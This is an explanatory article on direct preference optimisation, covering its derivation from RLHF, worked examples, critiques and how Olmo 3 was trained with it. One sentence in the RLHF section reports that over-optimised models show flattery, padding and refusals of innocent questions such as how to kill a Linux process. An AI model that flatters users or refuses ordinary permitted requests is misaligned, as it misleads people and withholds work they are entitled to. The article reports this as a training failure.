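# Direct preference optimisation, and its limits for user control and for adding new preferences

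## What preference training is and what a user might want to change

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant. In *Lecture 1* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert describes DPO as dominant among open models in 2024, several of which he used it to build.

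A model trained with DPO has one fixed compromise between the preferences in its training data. Someone who wants a different compromise, or wants to add a preference missing from the data, usually has to train the model again. How much this matters depends on what they want to change, and "control" can mean several different things.

### From predicting text to answering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. It produces an answer by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model and its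 actions are answers. Preference training changes only these probabilities. When it makes some answers more likely, others must become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest part of training, uses trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. It produces a model that is good at continuing text, which is different from answering a question. The RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only had pretraining, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

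Supervised fine-tuning does the first part of that conversion. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of those answers. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to different text. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

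Written demonstrations have two drawbacks. Someone has to be able to write them, and each one gives the model a single answer to copy, without showing which other answers are nearly as good and which are bad. Comparisons avoid both problems. Most people who could not write a great poem can still pick the better of two. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, both for human labellers and for the AI models that now do much of the labelling.

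A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The label means only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong. Labellers also disagree, and on InstructGPT's data they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the preferred answer was more accurate but also friendlier and twice as long, the label doesn't show which of these differences led the labeller to choose it.

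### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. Further training starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model for measuring how far the policy has moved.

The next stage trains a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs this number.

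Turning verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73.1% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. A pair in the right order by a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and the same pair in the wrong order has a loss of 1.31. Since the formula uses only differences between rewards, adding ten points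 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss.

The assumption works well in practice, but it is less well justified than its wide use suggests. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that the model was made for matching players in games, and that it is not obvious why it should apply to answers, only a few of which are ever compared with each other. They do provide a theoretical basis for using it with neural networks.

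In the last stage the policy learns from the reward model. It draws a prompt, generates an answer and receives the score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here and needed no new human labels. The quantity that training maximises has two parts:

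average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. An answer that the policy has made twice as likely contributes 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and one it has made half as likely contributes −0.69. The average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly. People often loosely call it a distance, although swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

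The number β controls how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far will get high scores that mean little. Second, without the penalty, the policy would tend to produce only a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, users see over-optimisation as padding, flattery, and refusals of innocent questions such as how to kill a Linux process.

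This training improved the answers enough that labellers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It also took much less computing than pretraining. The final version of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). Retraining is therefore fairly easy for the developer, but it is close to impossible for someone who only uses the model, because it requires access to the parameters and the hardware, and usually new comparisons too. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000.

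### Strength, balance and new criteria

User control means that a person using a finished model can change how it behaves, with a predictable effect and without training. They might change three kinds of things, and a method that works for one may be useless for the others.

Sometimes a user wants more or less of what training put in. The RLHF Book compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One is blunt (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it), and the other is warm, offering sympathy and suggesting a single practice run. If preference training has pushed a model far towards the warm manner, a user might like the direction but find the result cloying. That user wants to change the *strength*, meaning how far the model moves from the reference model. β controls this during training. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the policy barely moves with a large β, while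 a small one leaves it free to move and it may overshoot. But changing the strength affects everything the training taught. If the same training also taught the model to be careful about medical advice, halving the strength removes some of that care along with some of the warmth.

A pharmacist and a parent might instead disagree about *balance*, which is how much of one criterion to give up for another. A criterion is any one respect in which people judge answers, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The pharmacist asks which doses of a common painkiller are dangerous and wants a full answer. The parent is setting up the same assistant for a twelve-year-old and wants it to hold back. Both accept that answers should be helpful and harmless, and neither wants a weaker version of the training.

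Ordinary preference training settles this question once, often without stating the answer. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length into one number. The right compromise can be unsettled even within a single team. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what the team really cared about.

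Preference weights make the compromise explicit. They are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each criterion counts. Each criterion has its own reward, and multiplying each reward by its preference weight and adding the results gives a single reward that reflects a chosen balance. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 1 and 2. The pharmacist, with preference weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, values A at 2.25 and B at 1.25. The parent, with the preference weights reversed, values A at 0.75 and B at 1.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the pharmacist picks A 73.1% of the time and the parent picks B 73.1% of the time. If equal numbers of their labels are pooled without recording who gave which, A wins half the comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pool then gives both answers the same reward, although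 neither person values them equally.

If one model is as harmless as another and more helpful, nobody who cares about only those two criteria has a reason to choose the other. Removing every option that is beaten in this way leaves the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no criterion can improve without loss on another. Setting preference weights means choosing a point on the front, and no calculation can determine which point is right. But the front does give a way to judge methods for changing the balance. A good method moves the model along the front, so that the parent gets more caution for the least possible loss of helpfulness, rather than losing helpfulness for little added caution. Strength also matters, because a policy that must stay close to the reference model can reach fewer trade-offs.

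The last kind of change is adding a criterion that the training data doesn't cover. For example, a charity might want every answer to suit a nine-year-old reader. If the labellers never considered reading level, the pairs contain no reliable evidence about it, and adjusting the existing preference weights won't help, because none of them controls reading level. The charity can put the request in the prompt. InstructGPT followed such explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did, but it performed worse when an instruction contained several. A request that usually works also gives the charity less control than a setting with a predictable effect.

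Identifying which kind of change a user wants requires knowing what was in the preference data, because the wording of the request is not enough. "Give me shorter answers" is a request about strength if preference training made answers longer in general and the user would be happy with less of its whole effect. It is about balance if brevity was one of the criteria in the data, and it adds a new criterion if brevity was not.

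Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that no training process could satisfy everyone at once. As one remedy, they suggested a model that takes a particular group's preferences as part of its input. Later researchers have built several forms of this, called conditioned models.

DPO replaces the last two stages of RLHF, the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, with a single loss computed directly on the preference pairs. Without a separate score to reweight or extend afterwards, the strength and balance chosen in training are fixed in the finished model's parameters, and it is an open question how much of either a user can still change.

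## How DPO trains a model from pairs of answers

DPO does not need a separate reward model because a formula links rewards to policies. For any reward, the formula gives the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally produce. It can also be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is ideal. Rafailov and colleagues used the rearranged formula to rewrite the reward model's loss so that it contains only probabilities from the policy and the reference model.

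### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both parts are averages over the policy's answers, so for one prompt x they fit inside a single average. Training should maximise the average, over answers y drawn from π, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), everything then fits inside one logarithm:

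log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The average of this is almost a KL divergence. The denominator takes the reference model's probability for an answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. These products do not sum to one over all answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total fixes that:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

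π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The total Z(x), known as the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is lowest when π and π\* assign identical probabilities, so the best policy is π\*.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt: A is brief, B is detailed and C is off topic. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters prefer B to each of the others 73.1% of the time and split evenly between A and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B's reward is then 1 higher than the others', so we can set B's reward to 1 and the others' to 0. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.39 for B and 1 for A and C.

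| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(r/β) | Best policy | β log(π\*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.171 | −0.535 |
| B (detailed) | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.760 | 0.465 |
| C (off topic) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.069 | −0.535 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 2.917 | 1 | |

The best policy gives B 76% of the time. Its average reward is 0.760 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.450, so it scores 0.760 − 0.5 × 0.450 = 0.535 on the penalised objective. The reference model incurs no penalty but gives B less often, so it scores 0.300. A policy that always gave B would get the full reward of 1, but the penalty would reduce its score to 0.398.

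A is still 2.5 times as likely as C, as in the reference model, because the two have equal rewards and their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. Where the labels show no preference between two answers, the trained policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities.

The result also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives B 99.99% of the time. At β = 2, it gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.419, 0.414 and 0.167, so the brief answer, A, remains slightly more likely than the detailed answer, B, even though raters clearly prefer B.

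Researchers in reinforcement learning derived this formula before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite them for it. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum for a real model.

### Removing the reward from the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

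r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This still contains Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the term β log Z(x) is the same for both. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

This holds for the example in the table. The last column gives 0.465 for B and −0.535 for A, a difference of 1, and σ(1) is 0.731, the share of raters who preferred B.

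So far π\* has been the best policy for a known reward. DPO applies the same relationship to a policy that is still in training and a reward that nobody knows. Any policy π is the best one for some reward, namely

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference model and negative for answers that have become less likely. DPO puts it where the reward model's score stood in the old loss:

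loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ), averaged over all pairs

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other one. People already trained reward models this way, except that the language model itself now produces the scores. In the ideal case, once the implicit reward fits the labels as well as possible, no further reinforcement learning is needed, because the policy is already the best one for that reward.

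The penalty for moving away from the reference model is built into β and the log-ratios, so the loss has no separate term for it. To represent a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.5, training has to multiply the odds of B against A by e², or about 7. At β = 0.1, the same difference requires a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

An implicit reward is only meaningful relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. The true rewards in the example were 0, 1 and 0, and the implicit rewards are all lower by β log Z = 0.535. Another prompt would have a different Z and so a different offset. Whether to keep a separate reward model depends partly on how well implicit rewards rank answers outside the training data.

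*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three other attempts from 2023 to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF penalises the model unless the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the other by a fixed margin, and adds a term that keeps good answers likely. RRHF and PRO use ranked lists of answers, and RRHF still needs a reward model to produce the ranking. None of the three losses compares the policy with a reference model, so they can score a pair differently from DPO. In the example, if the policy gave A and B equal probability, the fixed-margin measure would show no preference for B, but DPO's loss would count this as some progress because the reference model had favoured A.

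DPO can also train on rankings of several answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) cancels in the same way under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings.

### What each update does

Training changes the parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. The gradient of the loss (the direction of fastest increase, written ∇) for one pair is

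−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

Training moves against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other one. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities have no gradient and do not appear in the bracket. The β at the front scales the whole step.

The factor in the middle, σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ), sets how much a pair counts. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the implicit reward already puts in the right order by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, so it hardly affects the parameters any more. A pair in the wrong order by the same margin has a weight of 0.95. (The derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two answers inside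 σ, which would give most weight to the pairs that need it least. The formula in the main text is correct, and Lambert derives it line by line in *Lecture 6*.)

This factor also determines where training stops. When raters disagree, the data contains pairs that pull the model in opposite directions. In the three-answer example, 73.1% of the comparisons between A and B are labelled B over A, and 26.9% are labelled A over B. At the optimum, each pair of the first kind has a weight of σ(−1) = 0.269 and each pair of the second kind has a weight of σ(1) = 0.731. The total pull in each direction is therefore 0.731 × 0.269, and the two cancel. If all pairs had the same weight, the more common label would always have the stronger pull, and B's advantage would grow without limit.

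Rafailov and colleagues tried a loss that simply raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, a model trained this way produced text consisting mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to the unrestricted lowering of probabilities, since a model can always make an answer less likely.

Even with this weighting, training can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it still falls if the other answer loses probability faster.

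### The training loop

In practice a DPO run goes as follows.

1. Choose a reference model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, and make two copies of it. Freeze one. The other is the policy.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model and have people, or another model, label the better one. Alternatively, take an existing set of pairs. If a different model wrote those answers and is not available, first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so that the data resembles what it would produce.
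3. Compute the log-probability of every answer under the frozen copy, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These numbers never change, so store them. Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at about half.
4. Take a batch of pairs and compute the same log-probabilities under the policy.
5. For each answer, subtract the stored number from the policy's number and multiply by β to get its implicit reward. Subtract the other answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's to get the margin. The loss is −log σ(margin).
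6. Average the loss over the batch, compute the gradient and adjust the policy's parameters slightly. Return to step 4 with the next batch.

Suppose that, early in training on the example, the policy's probabilities have moved to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. For a pair labelled B over A, the implicit rewards are 0.5 × log(0.40/0.30) = 0.144 and 0.5 × log(0.42/0.50) = −0.087. The margin is 0.231 and the loss is 0.584, down from 0.693 at the start. The pair now has a weight of 0.44. Even at the optimum, the average loss on comparisons of A and B would be 0.582, because no policy can agree with every rater when the raters disagree.

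The policy never generates an answer inside this loop, which accounts for most of the computation DPO saves compared with RLHF with PPO. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, count four networks in RLHF with PPO: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how much reward a partly written answer will receive. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and because the reference model is frozen, it can process the answers before training starts. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

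Xiao and Zhu classify DPO as offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without exploring. PPO keeps sampling and scoring new answers, so it can find good kinds of answers that are not in the data. DPO learns about such answers only through their resemblance to answers in the pairs.

### How far the equivalence with RLHF holds

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio of two policies excludes no reward that DPO needs to learn. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so it makes no difference which one a method finds. Every family of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the family gives this function, whose values in the example are −0.535,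 0.465 and −0.535.

The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by the reward factor. Language models meet the second condition in principle, since they give every token some probability above zero.

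The derivation makes the stronger assumption that the policy can take any set of probabilities, as if it had a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing its probability for one answer also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward the model can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

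The counterexample has three answers with true rewards of 2 (middling), 3 (best) and 1 (worst). The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, in that order, so making the middling answer more likely makes the best one less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. If nearly all the pairs compare the middling answer with the worst one, DPO raises θ to fit those labels. With β = 2, θ ends near 0.5, where the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best answer is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.88, even though every label came from the true reward and data was unlimited. RLHF with the same policy and the true reward would lower θ instead, because it optimises the average reward directly.

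A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and the example does not show how large the effect is in a model with billions of parameters. But it does identify a real difference between the methods. Doubling the number of comparisons of one pair can change the result in a real model, although it would not change the optimum if the policy could take any set of probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They report that it consistently matches held-out human preferences better than DPO does, which suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

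Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise another objection, about the reference model. Under the best policy, the log-odds of the preferred answer against the other equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model favours the worse answer strongly enough, the sum stays negative and the worse answer remains more likely. This happened in the three-answer example at β = 2, where A remained slightly more likely than B. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation relies on the unstated assumption that this never happens. When it does, they claim, DPO and RLHF have different objectives, with DPO maximising the improvement over the reference model.

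The practical warning is sound, because a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the policy favours the preferred answers. But the claim about different objectives seems too strong. At β = 2, the implicit rewards of B and A at the RLHF optimum still differ by exactly 1, and the DPO loss, given enough labels, is still lowest there. Both methods would leave A ahead, because at this β the penalty for moving further would outweigh the gain in reward. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also ends with the worse answer ahead in such cases, and regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds to the RLHF objective a constraint that favours the preferred answer in absolute terms.

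### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the results matter mainly as the evidence that led others to adopt DPO.

The first task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier labelled the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening, giving 150,000 labelled pairs. Because the classifier's score was defined as the true reward, the team could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with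 PPO given direct access to the classifier's scores. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so the gap must come from how well each one optimises it, which depends partly on how well the team ran PPO.

For summarisation, the team used Reddit posts and human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They started from a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already trained on human-written summaries, and they barely tuned β for this task. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of its comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, where token choice is more random, PPO's results fell as low as those of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

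They also checked GPT-4's verdicts against people's. In 272 judgements by volunteers, nearly all current or recent Stanford students, DPO's summaries beat PPO's 58% of the time. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the lead is real but modest. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 47% of the time when the team asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when they also asked for concision. GPT-4 tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and the team used the wording that asked for concision for their main results. Pairs of volunteers judging the same summaries agreed 65% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them.

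The same models then summarised news articles, which they had not seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO 26%. Both did much worse than on Reddit posts, but DPO still did better than PPO, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts.

The dialogue experiment is weaker as a comparison with RLHF because the team had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. The experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preference pair. The team started from Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. No fine-tuned version existed for this task, so they made a reference model by training on the preferred answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred answers. It did about as well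 as, or better than, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The team used this best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO because the public PPO model they tried did no better than the base Pythia model at any setting.

The dialogue test also shows how easily a single score can hide the balance between criteria. The labels covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4 was asked only which answer was more helpful, so a model that had become more helpful by being less careful could have scored well. GPT-4 also made plain mistakes as a judge. In one example, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2 and answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred answer was 11, and GPT-4 chose it as accurate.

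According to Lambert, others reproduced DPO's success only around the autumn of 2023, when they found suitable data and settings, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research. Developers of open models still use DPO, usually as one of several training stages. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, was trained with DPO on worked reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, and a month later NVIDIA combined DPO with a related loss to train Nemotron 3. Lambert thinks DPO reliably produces a good model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers get higher peak performance from other methods.

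## Choosing the data and settings, and recognising a bad run

To train a model with DPO, a developer chooses prompts, answers, labels, a reference model and a few numerical settings. The developer makes all these choices before anyone uses the model, and together they determine its strength and balance.

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data, the settings and some of the failed attempts. The two main versions are Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

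### Where the answers come from

Both answers in a pair can come from the model being trained, from other models or from people. Labels on the model's own answers apply to what it actually writes, whereas lowering the probability of an answer it would never have written achieves little. Answers from other sources often exist already, and they can be better than anything the model could write.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, compared these options on mathematics problems, using two sizes of the Baichuan2 model. For the model's own answers, they had it write eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, using the standard solution as a guide. For outside answers, they used the standard solutions as the preferred ones and the output of Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as the rejected ones. GPT-4 then scored the trained models' solutions to test problems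 from 1 to 5. The table gives the share that scored 5.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Standard solutions | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Standard solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best when trained on pairs in which they had written both the preferred and the rejected answer, although for the larger model the lead over using only outside answers was less than a point. Pairing a correct textbook solution with the model's own mistake, which Yan and colleagues describe as common in industry, brought almost no improvement. However, changing the source of the answers also changed the gap in quality between them, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

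Olmo 3 suggests that the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers matters a lot. In an approach the team calls delta learning, they took the preferred answer for most prompts from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of the size, so Olmo itself wrote neither. Further fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think on the larger model's answers alone made it worse, but the same answers became useful when the team paired each with a much worse one.

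The team also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models. The first version of this dataset did no better than the one they had used for Olmo 2. They suspect that the models in the pool had all become too good, leaving little contrast within a pair. They then included answers from weak models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Before DPO, a 7B development model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks. DPO raised this to 55.4 with the first version of the judged pairs and 57.4 with the revised version. The Qwen pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4.

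### Who labels them, and on which prompts

Human labels are direct evidence of what people want, but they are slow and expensive to collect. An AI judge is cheap and can label hundreds of thousands of pairs, but its biases go into the data. Olmo's Qwen pairs need no judge, because the team assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This is the cheapest option, but some of the labels must be wrong. The labels also don't score helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity separately, so nobody can later work out from them how much each criterion counted.

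The choice of prompts affects the balance too. Of the roughly 260,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, about 28% are chat or precise instructions, 16% are coding, 10% are mathematics and another 10% concern safety. Even the developer finds it hard to predict the effect of changing these shares. When the Olmo team added coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks fell. The team eventually designed nine mixtures by hand, trained on each and kept the best.

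### The reference model and the numbers

A better reference model tends to give a better final model. The Olmo team started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which raised the average score of an intermediate version from 44.5 to 47.8. The final model also keeps the reference model's behaviour where the preference data has few relevant examples.

β acts only during training, although some methods can imitate a different β afterwards. Olmo 3 used a β of 5, which looks very strict beside the 0.1 that Yan and colleagues used in one of their experiments, but the two numbers belong to different losses. Olmo's loss is length-normalised, meaning that it divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written |y|:

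loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

A β of 5 in this loss is equivalent to 0.01 in the ordinary one for two answers of 500 tokens each, and to 0.1 for two answers of 50 tokens each. Someone who copies a β from a published recipe without checking which loss it belongs to could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

| Setting | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
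|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| β (length-normalised) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| GPUs | 32 | 64–128 | 16 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. For 7B Instruct, it was 80 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. The Olmo team kept β fixed and varied the learning rate and the number of pairs. β determines where training would end if it ran to the optimum, but a single pass with small steps may stop well short of that, so the learning rate and the number of pairs also control how much training changes the model.

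The stopping point also affects the balance. With the Qwen pairs, scores on AlpacaEval (a chat benchmark) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) were still rising. The team had to compromise because no single number of pairs was best for every benchmark.

One pass over the data is normal. Yan and colleagues tried two passes with the 33B model on a large general dataset. Accuracy on held-out pairs improved much more slowly in the second pass, which they interpret as overfitting.

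A single run takes little compute by the standards of model training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused Olmo 3's DPO settings but cut the maximum length to 2,048 tokens, which kept 87% of the answers complete and made training nine times faster. Each run took five hours on six NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Finding good settings takes much longer. All post-training of Olmo 3 Think 32B took about nine days on a large cluster, because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

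### Where DPO sits in the pipeline

Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, in which a program checks many of the answers, for example against a known solution in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains this order for models that act on a user's behalf. Supervised fine-tuning comes first because it takes few resources and because the model must be able to produce valid attempts before reinforcement learning can grade them. DPO comes next, to establish manners and safety before reinforcement learning starts to weaken them in exchange for a higher task completion rate. Reinforcement learning, the most resource-intensive and fragile stage, comes last.

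The scores of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct show what each training stage contributed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 74.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 86.6 after DPO and 93.4 after reinforcement learning, the final stage. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8. Its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 with DPO and finished at 89.5. DPO greatly improved the model's chat quality but slightly lowered its safety score. Reinforcement learning then improved its mathematics but reversed some of the chat gain, and users receive only the model that results.

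DPO is still in use in 2026. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained first to copy a teacher model and then with one pass of length-normalised DPO, again with a β of 5 but with only about 18,000 pairs. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model trained without separate supervised fine-tuning. Its developers added an element of supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss where needed. They ran DPO twice, first on a broad mixture and then on long research tasks, as a cheaper way to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists DPO among the three usual parts of post-training. Two model reports and a general description don't establish how common DPO is among new models.

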